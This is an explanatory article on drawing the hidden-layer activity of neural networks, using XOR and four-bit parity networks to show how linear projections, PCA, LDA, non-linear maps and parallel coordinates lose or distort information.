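# Visualising the hidden activity of neural networks: projections, non-linear maps and parallel coordinates

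## What is hidden-node activity, and what can be drawn of it?

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another list that serves as its answer. The intermediate values it computes along the way are its hidden activity. Researchers have drawn these values since the 1980s, mostly to find out how a network tells one kind of input from another. When there are only two or three values for each input, the input can be plotted as a point on an ordinary graph. Larger networks have hundreds or thousands of values, too many for such a graph. For these networks, a linear projection flattens the points onto a plane, a non-linear map rearranges them so that near neighbours stay near where possible, and a parallel-coordinates plot keeps every value but draws each point as a zigzag line.

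### Nodes, weights and training

The units of a network (nodes, or neurons) stand in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and every layer between them is a hidden layer made of hidden nodes. A single hidden node does very little. It multiplies each value from the layer before by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through an activation function. For node $j$,

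$$h_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,a_k\Big)$$

where $a_k$ is the value of node $k$ in the layer before, $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the connection between the two nodes, and $b_j$ is the bias.

The simplest activation function is a step, which gives the node the value 1 if its total, $z$, is above zero and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is a smooth version of the step that approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. Many later networks use the rectified linear function, $\max(0,z)$, which has no upper limit. The activation function must be non-linear because, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, hidden nodes with linear activation functions bring no advantage.

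That chapter also sets out the training method now known as backpropagation. The weights start as small random numbers. The network computes an output for an example, the training program compares it with the desired output, and error signals pass backwards through the layers to determine how each weight should change. After many small changes, the outputs are close to the targets. Because the starting weights are random, two networks can learn the same task equally well and still have different hidden activity. Most pictures of hidden activity come from networks that perform classification. These networks usually have one output node for each class and assign an input to the class whose node has the highest value.

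### The table behind the pictures

Once a network is trained and its weights are fixed, we can run a whole dataset through it and record the activation of every node in one hidden layer. This gives a table with a row for each input and a column for each node. Each row is an activation vector. If we give each node its own axis, the axes form the layer's hidden space, and each activation vector is a point in it.

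The table soon gets large. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) ran 2,000 test images through networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 nodes each, which produced two million numbers per layer.

Such a table can be drawn as dots in two ways. The more common picture has a dot for each input and places inputs with similar rows close together, so it shows which inputs the network treats alike. The other has a dot for each node and places nodes close together if their activities rise and fall together. For this second picture, Rauber and colleagues define the dissimilarity of nodes $i$ and $j$ as $1-|r_{ij}|$, where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between their columns. If one node is on exactly when another is off, their correlation is −1. The absolute value makes their dissimilarity 0, because the two nodes carry the same information.

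Both pictures depend on the dataset as much as on the network. A node that has the same value for every input in the dataset looks idle, even if other inputs would activate it.

### A network small enough to plot

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the classic small problem that needs hidden nodes. The input is two bits, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If the four possible inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, the two with answer 1 (01 and 10) are at opposite corners. An output node connected directly to the inputs can only divide the square along a straight line, and no straight line separates those two corners from the other two. Rumelhart and colleagues explain the difficulty by noting that networks without hidden nodes give similar outputs to similar inputs, whereas XOR requires the same output for the inputs that overlap least.

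Two hidden nodes are enough to fix this. The first, $h_1$, switches on when at least one input is 1, and the second, $h_2$, when both are. (Step functions with weights of 1 and biases of −0.5 and −1.5 achieve this.) The output is $h_1-h_2$. If we plot the inputs again with $h_1$ on the horizontal axis and $h_2$ on the vertical one, input 00 lands at (0,0), input 11 at (1,1), and inputs 01 and 10 both at (1,0). A straight line can now separate (1,0), where the answer should be 1, from the other two points, and the output node applies such a boundary. The plot loses no information because it shows both dimensions of the hidden space.

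The same plot is useful for showing why training failed. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck, both with two hidden nodes. In the stuck network, the second input turned on both hidden nodes whenever it was 1. Inputs 01 and 11, which need different answers, therefore sat at or near the same corner of the plot, and the network gave 0.5 for both. The plot would show a user that the hidden layer had merged these two inputs, while the error alone would show only that two of the four answers were wrong.

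The activity of three hidden nodes can still be drawn as a point in a cube. In another experiment in the same chapter, a network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden nodes and reproduce them at its output. One trained network placed four of the patterns at the corners of one face of the cube and the other four at the midpoints of the edges of the opposite face. The drawing makes these half-values obvious, although the task did not require them. A binary code using all eight corners would also have worked, and Rumelhart and colleagues report that training often produces it.

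According to *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), this way of plotting gives hints about how a network has solved its problem, but it is useful only for hidden layers of three nodes or fewer.

### The four-bit parity network

The smallest example beyond that limit has four hidden nodes. Parity extends XOR to longer inputs. The answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing one bit always changes the answer, so the most similar inputs belong to different classes.

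Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network that solves the problem by counting. For four bits it has four hidden nodes, and node $j$ fires (takes the value 1) when at least $j$ of the inputs are 1. In the version used from here on, every weight into the hidden layer is 1, the biases are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5, and the activation function is a step. The output is

$$h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4.$$

Take the input 0110. Two bits are on, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ fire, and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. With a third bit on, $h_3$ fires as well and the output goes up to 1. The nodes respond only to how many bits are on and ignore which ones, so the sixteen possible inputs share just five activation vectors:

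| Inputs that are 1 | Activation vector | Number of inputs at this point | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1110 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |

The network maps the odd inputs to two separate points and the even inputs to three, and the classes alternate along the way from 0000 to 1111. It never makes a mistake, but a user who expected a good network to show one cluster per class would misjudge it. A plot of the sixteen inputs would show only five dots, and readers could not tell how many inputs each dot stands for unless its size showed the number.

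A picture with a dot for each node looks quite different. Over the sixteen inputs, the dissimilarity defined above is 0.55 between $h_2$ and $h_3$, 0.62 between $h_1$ and $h_2$ and between $h_3$ and $h_4$, and 0.93 between $h_1$ and $h_4$. A faithful picture would therefore keep the nodes in their counting order, with $h_1$ and $h_4$ far apart. It would show that the nodes form a graded series, but not which inputs are odd.

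Networks that learn parity from examples are less regular than this construction. The four-bit solution that Rumelhart and colleagues obtained, after 2,825 presentations of each pattern, was roughly its mirror image, counting zeros instead of ones. An informal recent rerun, cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, started the biases at values that favoured the counting code, but only two of the four hidden nodes in its main run became clean counters. The other two responded to particular patterns. The construction is also not always the smallest possible. Rumelhart and colleagues held that parity on $N$ bits needs at least $N$ hidden nodes if the inputs have no direct connection to the output, but Setiono and Hui's *Some n-bit parity problems are solvable by feedforward networks* (1993) found exceptions. The counting network is a useful example because every value in it is known exactly, so any distortion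 in a picture of it must come from the drawing method.

### From weight diagrams to deep networks

Many early pictures showed weights but not activity. A Hinton diagram is a grid with a square for each weight, larger for stronger weights. A bond diagram shows the network itself, with triangles of different sizes marking the weights. In *Neural Network Visualization*, Wejchert and Tesauro (1989) followed the weights through training. They showed, for instance, how a network that learned to report the majority among its inputs moved from small random weights to nearly uniform ones.

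Other researchers studied the activity of the hidden nodes. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk (1987) learned to turn written English into speech sounds. A cluster analysis of its hidden activity grouped the nearest points step by step into a tree, which sorted the letter-to-sound pairs sensibly. Chan (1991) found that a network's internal code depended on how the training patterns were represented and how similar they were, as well as on the network's structure.

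An early study, Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, also showed that cluster analysis can mislead. It examined a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden nodes, trained on 2,998 one-syllable words. The network pronounced every training word correctly, but the cluster tree put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", which wrongly suggested that the network had missed the exceptions to the spelling rules. Bullinaria's explanation is that the distances between points were all much the same, so the clusters meant little, and that the network itself does not use these distances. Its output nodes take weighted sums of the hidden nodes' activations.

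In the early 2000s, visualisations began to focus more on the data. Duch (2003), in *Coloring black boxes*, plotted a network's outputs for all its training examples together, and noted that the activity of two hidden nodes can be drawn without any special method. A pair of papers by Duch (2004), *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, dealt with larger hidden layers and included parity among the test problems. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, complained that earlier visualisations had mostly studied the weights and ignored the data passing through them. This was a fair objection, because a large weight into a hidden node has little effect if the weight out of that node is small. Their program let a user click on a point in a brain scan and see which connections mattered for classifying it. In the same network, position and data value mattered most for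 one point outside the brain, while almost every input contributed for one point inside it.

Deep networks, which have more than one hidden layer, made the old diagrams harder to use. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) found that drawings of nodes and links work well for small networks but scale badly. *ActiVis* (2017), a tool for industrial models, instead shows a layer's activations as a matrix, next to a projection with a dot for each input. In its example, the groups of inputs become easier to tell apart from one layer to the next. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad write in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers* that projections have given good results but are often static, which makes the points' movement hard to follow.

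### What users want to know

Classifiers are usually judged by accuracy, a single number for the whole dataset. Duch objected in 2003 that accuracy cannot separate easy cases from difficult ones. All the errors may come from one distant region of the data. Two networks may make the same ten errors, one with near-certainty each time and the other by a narrow margin, and a user would have good reason to prefer the second. So a picture should first show which cases the network confuses.

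Users also want to know why a network produced a given output. Bullinaria mentions countries where a lender must give a reason for refusing credit, and where "because our neural network said so" would not count. Plots can help explain this kind of behaviour. For the stuck XOR network, the two merged dots show that the fault is in the hidden layer.

Duch asks whether a network might have some strange hidden behaviour that will produce completely wrong results on new cases. For safety-critical uses, this matters more than the network's score on old cases. A new input adds a row to the table and a dot to the picture. The user can check whether the dot falls among training examples of a single class, between two classes, or far from every training example.

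## Why does a picture lose information above three dimensions?

A user who checks where a new input falls among the training examples assumes that dots close together on the screen stand for inputs with similar activation vectors. This assumption is safe for two hidden nodes, and for three the user can turn the cube to see the depth that any single view hides. With four or more nodes, there are more axes than the picture can show, which can lead to two kinds of error. False neighbours are dots that lie close together although their activation vectors are far apart. Missing neighbours are inputs with similar activation vectors whose dots lie far apart. *Explanatory Visualization of Multidimensional Projections* (Martins, 2016) adds that it is hard to show users where in a picture the errors are, how large they are and which conclusions they affect.

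### Directions that a linear projection discards

A linear projection computes each screen coordinate as a weighted sum of the node values. If $P$ is the $2 \times n$ matrix of weights for $n$ nodes, an input with activation vector $h$ is drawn at $Ph$, and the gap on the screen between two inputs with activations $h$ and $h'$ is $P(h-h')$. Setting this gap to zero gives two equations in $n$ unknowns, so activations can differ along at least $n-2$ independent directions and still be drawn at the same point.

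A flat projection of the four-bit counting network's hidden vectors discards two of their four dimensions. If we plot $h_1$ against $h_2$, the vectors 1100, 1110 and 1111 all land at (1,1). Eleven of the sixteen inputs share that dot, and four of them have the opposite answer from the other seven.

A better choice of weights avoids this. With $h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4$ on the horizontal axis and $h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4$ on the vertical one, the five activation vectors land at (0,0), (1,1), (2,0), (3,1) and (4,0). They form a zigzag with the odd inputs on top and the even inputs below. But this projection also discards two directions, since no dot moves if $h_1$ and $h_3$ trade values, or $h_2$ and $h_4$. It can therefore hide what is strange about a new case, even though it separates the original five vectors. The vector 0010, which the intact network never produces, would land exactly on 1000. If a fault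 in the network produced it, the user would see an ordinary odd input.

### Merging and tearing

No continuous map can avoid such collisions, even a non-linear one that bends and stretches the hidden space. The reason is easiest to see one dimension lower, where the rim of a clock face is mapped to a straight line.

Suppose we give every point on the rim a position on the line, without any jumps. For any point, we can subtract the position of the opposite point from its own. If we then move halfway round the rim, the two points swap roles, so the difference changes sign. Because it changes without jumping, it must be zero somewhere on the way, and there two opposite points have the same position on the line. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem is the same result for a sphere and a plane. Every continuous map from the surface of a ball to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Any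 solid region with three or more dimensions contains spheres like this.

To avoid merging points, we have to tear the shape. If we cut the clock's rim between 12 and 1 and straighten it, no two hours coincide, but 12 and 1 end up at opposite ends of the line and become missing neighbours. If we instead squash the rim onto a vertical line, 1 lands on 11 and 2 lands on 10, making each pair false neighbours.

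Lui, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* that every map to fewer dimensions creates false neighbours, loses true ones, or does both. They used two measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of a point's neighbours in the picture that are also its neighbours in the original space, so false neighbours lower it. Recall is the share of a point's original neighbours that are still its neighbours in the picture, so missing neighbours lower it. Perfect recall is equivalent to continuity, and a continuous map has perfect precision only if it never merges two points. No map to fewer dimensions can have both perfect precision and perfect recall throughout a region.

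They also proved that, for continuous maps, precision in the worst part of the picture falls exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. For a sense of scale, suppose that points fill a ball evenly and a projection flattens the ball onto a disc. Flattening never lengthens a distance, so recall is perfect. But of the points that land within half a radius of the disc's centre, about 36% were within half a radius of the ball's centre if the ball had three dimensions, and only about 0.13% if it had ten.

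These theorems are about solid regions, which contain infinitely many points. A dataset is finite, so a screen always has room to show 2,000 inputs as 2,000 separate dots. For finite data, the picture loses information because it distorts the distances between the inputs.

### Equal distances

Three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, forming a triangle. A fourth such point must lie outside the plane, forming a tetrahedron. In $n$ dimensions, there can be $n+1$ such points. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) uses the example of eleven points in ten dimensions to show why a flat map of high-dimensional data cannot be faithful.

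Classifiers that work well come close to this case. Suppose that a hidden layer has ten nodes and each of ten classes switches on a different one. All the classes are then $\sqrt 2$ apart, so no two are more alike than any other two. No flat picture can keep these distances equal. Even with four classes at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. With ten classes spaced evenly around a circle, opposite classes are 3.2 times as far apart as adjacent ones. Other layouts reduce this ratio, but none brings it down to 1. The user can still see that there are ten separate groups, but adjacent groups aren't necessarily similar, because some groups have to be adjacent.

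The nearly equal distances in Bullinaria's network pose the same problem. A dot picture would have had to show an order among the words that was not in the data, as the cluster tree did.

### The crowding problem

High-dimensional spaces also have far more room at moderate distances than a plane. The space within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^2$ in a plane and as $r^{10}$ in ten dimensions, so doubling the distance multiplies that space by 4 in the plane and by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

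If 1,024 inputs are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball around an input of interest, on average only one lies within half the ball's radius of the centre. Suppose we draw the ball as a disc, with one dot in the inner circle of half the radius. The ring around that circle has three times its area, so it holds three dots at the same spacing, which leaves 1,020 without a place. If we pack them in tightly, inputs that were only moderately similar look like close neighbours. If we keep the spacing, the disc's radius must be sixteen times larger, which makes moderate distances look enormous.

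Van der Maaten and Hinton named this the crowding problem. It affects Stochastic Neighbor Embedding (SNE), an earlier method whose layout behaves as if springs connected the dots. Moderately distant dots end up too far out, so their springs pull them back. Each spring pulls only weakly, but together the many springs crush the dots into the middle of the map and close the gaps between natural clusters. The same thing happens in Sammon mapping, a much older method. Van der Maaten and Hinton's own method, t-SNE, relieves the crowding by allowing moderate distances to become much longer in the picture. The example's ten dimensions are realistic, since they give that number as roughly right for the images of handwritten digits in their experiments.

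### How many dimensions would be enough?

If two dimensions are too few, it is natural to ask how many would do. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives an answer that holds for any data. In the version that Dasgupta and Gupta (2002) prove in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, $N$ points can be mapped to $k$ dimensions with every squared distance changing by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, provided that

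$$k \ge \frac{4\ln N}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The proof uses a random linear projection, rescaled to correct for the average shrinkage. For a single pair of points, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/N^2$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chances for all pairs add up to less than 1, and at least one projection must keep the error within $\varepsilon$ for every pair. The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

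For 2,000 points and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the formula gives about 1,750 dimensions. This is more than the 1,000 nodes in each hidden layer that Rauber and colleagues drew, so at this tolerance the lemma does not justify removing any dimensions from their data. A 20% change in a squared distance is only about a 10% change in the distance itself, and allowing 20% in the distance lowers the figure to about 620. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, gives a similar example with small digit images, which have only 64 features, too few for the lemma to justify any reduction.

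The formula never gives a number of dimensions close to two. For 2,000 points, it gives more than 180 even when $\varepsilon$ is almost 1, where the guarantee is nearly worthless.

This does not prove that every picture of 2,000 points is bad. The bound is sufficient for any data, and particular data may need far fewer dimensions. Two thousand points on a straight line need one, with no distortion at all, and any $N$ points fit exactly into $N-1$ dimensions. But the bound is not just pessimism. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, showed that for almost every useful value of $\varepsilon$ there are sets of points that really do need on the order of $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions, whatever kind of map one uses. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, has now settled the worst case for data with $d$ original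 dimensions. Up to a constant factor, the number needed is the smallest of

$$d,\qquad N-1,\qquad \frac{\ln(2+\varepsilon^2N)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and a linear map achieves it. For the hardest data, then, a non-linear map saves at most a constant factor. Its advantage has to come from some favourable shape in the data.

Dasgupta and Gupta cite a result by Noga Alon that any set of points at nearly equal distances from one another needs almost as many dimensions as the lemma allows. Such sets are not unusual, and the ten distinct classes are a smaller example.

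Some datasets need many dimensions even if distances only have to be right on average, with a few large errors allowed. According to *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Dimensionality Reduction for Practical Measures* (2021), an average distortion of $\varepsilon$, or a stress of $\varepsilon$ (stress is an overall measure of error in the distances), requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions for these datasets. This bound no longer depends on the number of points, but it still rules out small errors in a plane.

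### Activity near a curve or a surface

Many pictures are still useful because activation vectors rarely fill the hidden space. Suppose a network with 1,000 hidden nodes processes photographs of one object on a turntable. Only the angle changes between photographs, so the activation vectors lie along a closed curve, which a loop on the screen can show well. The data have an intrinsic dimension of 1, which means that one value, the angle, is enough to specify a point, even though each point has 1,000 coordinates.

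The standard example of data with two intrinsic dimensions is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. A linear projection flattens the roll, so either its turns overlap or its width disappears. A non-linear map can unroll it and, as van der Maaten and Hinton note, get the short distances fairly right, but it distorts the long ones. In the counting network, the path from 0000 to 1111 has four steps of length 1. A map that straightens this path gets every step right but puts the two ends 4 apart, when they are only 2 apart in hidden space.

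A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a good picture. The Earth's surface has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but every flat map of it must tear the surface or put different places on top of each other.

For real networks, researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension from the data. The common estimators use the same growth of volume with distance that causes crowding. TwoNN, for example, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is $2^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions. This chance is one half on a line and less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions, so TwoNN can estimate $d$ from the ratios of these distances.

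Recent estimates for language models are well above two dimensions, but low compared with the size of the layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 dimensions in each of six models with 768 to 2,048 values per layer, or 1 to 3% of those available. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 values per layer.

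In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) give two reasons not to take these numbers literally. First, the usual estimators give values that are much too low when the true dimension is high. Second, the estimates typically rise over the early layers, which the true dimension cannot do in almost all networks. Their layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and such a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension, just as bending a thread cannot turn it into a sheet. The estimators therefore cannot be following the true dimension from layer to layer.

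The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of inputs. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares nouns with prepositions in the language model Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer when the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences of each word, the order reversed, so the first result may not mean that the model represents nouns more richly. Occurrences of the same word tend to cluster, so an estimator that uses only close neighbours measures how one word varies with its context, while one that uses more distant neighbours measures the variety of the vocabulary.

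The exact value matters less for drawing the activity than for a theory of networks. Crowding depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, which is close to what the estimators measure, even if "dimension" is the wrong name for it. At a value of 20, a flat picture of a whole layer will be badly crowded, probably more than the estimate suggests, because the known bias is downwards. A narrower set of inputs, such as the turntable photographs, may still give a good picture of the same layer.

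### Absent and unreadable information

In the losses described so far, the information is missing from the picture. Different tables of activations can produce the same picture, and neither skill nor software can then determine which table produced it. Information can also be present but unreadable, when the marks on the screen determine the values but a person cannot work them out.

A plot can preserve every value and still not let a viewer judge which points are similar, as an artificial example shows. Two node values with two decimals each can be combined into one number by interleaving their digits, so that (0.49, 0.99) becomes 0.4999. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both values. But when the combined numbers are plotted, the point (0.50, 0.00) becomes 0.5000 and lands right beside 0.4999, although the second node's values differ by 0.99. The point (0.49, 0.00), which is almost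 identical to (0.50, 0.00), becomes 0.4090 and lands much further away.

Parallel coordinates give every node its own axis, so they lose information only when drawn on a real screen. With 1,000 nodes, a screen 3,840 pixels wide has fewer than four pixels per axis, and 2,000 lines cross every axis. Clutter first makes the lines hard to read, but once enough of them cover the same pixels, the paths of individual lines can no longer be recovered from the image.

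We can find out which kind of loss a picture has by changing some values in the table and drawing it again. In the plot of $h_1$ against $h_2$ for the counting network, changing $h_4$ for every input would move no dots. In a parallel-coordinates plot the lines would move, though a reader might not notice. What the user should try next depends on the kind of loss. Zooming, filtering or highlighting a few inputs can make crowded lines readable. Zooming in on the dot at (1,1) will never separate the eleven inputs underneath it, but a second plot, of $h_3$ against $h_4$, splits them into three groups.

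## What do linear projections such as principal component analysis show?

The choice of weights determines what a linear projection hides. For the four-bit counting network, we could pick weights that separated the odd inputs from the even ones, but only because we knew what every node did. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the weights from the activations alone, by finding the directions in hidden space along which the activation vectors vary most.

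### How PCA chooses its view

PCA starts from the table of activations. The first step is to subtract each node's mean from its column, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. If $X$ is the centred table and $N$ the number of inputs, the second step is to compute the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{N}X^{\mathsf T}X.$$

In the covariance matrix, the entry for two nodes is positive if they tend to be above their means for the same inputs, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The diagonal holds each node's variance.

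This matrix gives the variance in every direction, not just along the node axes. Along a direction $v$ of length 1, the variance is $v^{\mathsf T}Cv$. The direction that makes it largest is the first principal component. The second is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. All of them are eigenvectors of $C$, which means that $C$ stretches or shrinks them without turning them:

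$$Cv_k=\lambda_k v_k.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$, so two components keep a share $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_k\lambda_k$ of the total.

The last step is to compute each input's score on each component $k$, which is the sum of the input's centred activations weighted by the entries of $v_k$. EPFL's *Principal component analysis*, a set of course notes, calls these weights loadings. The usual plot puts the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. A new input can go on the same plot, because computing its scores requires only the existing means and weights.

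The result of principal component analysis depends on the scale of each node's values. A rectified linear node with values up to 100 will dominate the first component, even if the next layer gives it almost no weight. Some programs therefore divide each node's values by their standard deviation, but then a nearly inactive node counts as much as a highly active one.

### Variance and the answer

For the sixteen inputs of the counting network, the first two components keep about 83% of the variance. The five activation vectors land on an arch:

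| Activation vector | Output | Position in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | (−0.85, −0.45) |
| 1000 | 1 | (−0.69, −0.22) |
| 1100 | 0 | (0, 0.45) |
| 1110 | 1 | (0.69, −0.22) |
| 1111 | 0 | (0.85, −0.45) |

The plot distorts some distances, even though a user might well be satisfied with 83%. The inputs 0000 and 1000, which have opposite answers, are 1 apart in hidden space but only 0.28 apart in the plot. The inputs 1000 and 1100 are also 1 apart in hidden space, but 0.96 apart in the plot. Someone who saw 0000 as an unlabelled dot would probably mistake it for another odd input.

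One reason is that the 83% is an average over inputs, and 0000 is only one input in sixteen. The plane keeps 98% of the squared distance from the mean for 1100, but only 64% for 0000. If we run PCA again with each of the five vectors counted once, the gap between 0000 and 1000 grows to 0.71. The share of variance only rises to 84%, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the two pictures differ.

The other reason is that PCA ignores the weights leading out of the hidden layer. The network's output is $h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4$, and we can work out how much of its variation comes from each component:

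| Component | Weights on $h_1$ to $h_4$ | Share of variance | Share of the output's variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16, 0.69, 0.69, 0.16 | 59.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.22, 0.67, −0.67, −0.22 | 22.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.69, −0.16, −0.16, 0.69 | 8.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.67, −0.22, 0.22, −0.67 | 8.6% | 60% |

The first principal component is roughly a count of the bits and contributes nothing to the answer. The last component, which a user would discard first, contributes the most. In the usual plot of the first two components, no straight line separates the odd inputs from the even ones. A straight line separates them perfectly in a plot of the second component against the fourth, although that plot keeps only 31% of the variance.

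PCA can also miss the shape of the data, because it uses only the covariance matrix. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three datasets with identical principal components: a single round-edged cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Using the class labels

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher, looks for directions that separate known classes. It compares the spread of the class means around the overall mean ($S_B$) with the spread of the inputs around their own class means ($S_W$), and chooses the direction $v$ that maximises

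$$\frac{v^{\mathsf T}S_Bv}{v^{\mathsf T}S_Wv}.$$

With $K$ classes there are at most $K-1$ useful directions, so two classes give a line and not a plane.

For the counting network, LDA finds weights in the proportion 1, −1, 1, −1, which are the network's output weights. Every odd input lands at 1 and every even input at 0. The spread within each class is then zero and the ratio that LDA maximises has no upper limit, so in practice a program has to add a small constant to the denominator. The LDA plot has one cluster for each class, but it does not show the five separate points in hidden space that are visible in the PCA plot.

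LDA chooses the direction that best separates the classes, so it can produce separation even when the labels are meaningless. In a layer with 1,000 nodes, there are so many directions that one will usually separate 500 randomly labelled inputs perfectly. To check for this, we can choose the direction using half of the inputs and plot the other half. If the classes still separate, the separation isn't just a result of the search.

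### Arches that come from the order of the data

The arch in the PCA plot comes from the path through the five vectors, not from parity. Each step from 0000 to 1111 switches on one more node, so the four steps have the same length and are at right angles to one another.

Random steps in a space with many dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a random walk gives an arch too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out its exact form. If the walk has $n$ steps and far more than $n$ dimensions, its score on component $k$ after $t$ steps is proportional to

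$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and component $k$ has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first score moves steadily from one end to the other. The second goes out and comes back. Since $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Higher components oscillate faster, and pairs of them trace the looping patterns known as Lissajous curves.

By this formula, the first component of a random walk made of pure noise has 61% of the variance and the second has 15%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formula on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. For the counting network, with each vector counted once, the shares are 65% and 18%, and they would approach the random walk's on a longer path of the same kind. So a high share of variance in two components doesn't show that only two things are changing in a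 sequence.

In the middle of training, the path of the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, looked almost the same as a random walk, except that the first principal component had a larger share of the variance. This suggests that the weights drift in a consistent direction as well as wandering. Earlier researchers had plotted the curves seen in these projections to learn about training, but a random walk would produce the same curves.

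The same effect can appear in plots of hidden activity. In many modern networks, each layer adds an update to the activation vector it receives, so a single input traces a path from layer to layer. If the updates are unrelated to one another, the path is a random walk. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes plots of such paths that people had read as two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers. In its simulations, a random walk in 5 dimensions still looks random in its first two principal components, but one in 500 dimensions seems to follow a definite course, even though its steps are random.

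A reply to the post warns against dismissing every arch. In several systems that develop in stages, the arch turned near the midpoint of development, even when that midpoint was not halfway through in time. The reply adds that the theory behind this is unfinished. Another reply proposes shuffling the data and testing whether the real eigenvalues are unusually large. That test would not help here, because shuffling removes each point's dependence on the one before it, so a random walk would be mistaken for a real finding. It would be better to compare the data with simulated random walks that have the same number and size of steps.

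The arch can also appear without random steps. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) found it in 2005 votes of the United States House of Representatives. The paper showed that an underlying order, such as left to right, produces the arch when only the distances between near neighbours are informative.

Smooth signals give oscillating components as well. Dyer and Kording, who were commenting on a paper by Shinn, explain that this happens with signals that are smooth in time or space and shifted relative to one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a small example with recordings from brain cells. All the cells respond to one bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but cell $i$ responds with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its activity is then approximately

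$$a_i z(t)+a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component in the shape of its slope, $z'(t)$. The same would happen if hidden nodes all responded to the angle of an object on a turntable but peaked at slightly different angles. A user might then conclude that the network encodes two properties of the photographs when it encodes only one.

### The Grand Tour

If no single projection is reliable, one option is to show many. Daniel Asimov's Grand Tour (1985) is an animation that rotates the data smoothly through randomly chosen projections and, given enough time, comes close to every possible view. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) describes it as a series of projection matrices $A_t$ with perpendicular columns of length 1. The program draws the projected data $XA_t$ and fills in the views between successive matrices.

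*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applies linear projections to small image classifiers. It focuses on the final layer, where a softmax function turns the ten outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that each number is the network's confidence in one class. PCA works poorly there. If ten equally common classes are all classified with full confidence, each class sits at its own corner of the output space and nine components each have 11% of the variance, so a plot of the first two shows no more of the variance than a plot of any other two.

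Linearity makes an animation of training readable. For a fixed projection $P$, an input with activation vector $h$ is always drawn as a dot at $Ph$, regardless of the other inputs. If its activations change to $h'$ in the next epoch (a full pass through the training data), the dot moves by exactly $P(h'-h)$, so a dot jumps only if its input's activations have changed. In t-SNE and similar non-linear maps, each position depends on the whole dataset. Li and colleagues found that such maps still differed clearly between epochs 30, 31 and 32, when the network had begun to settle.

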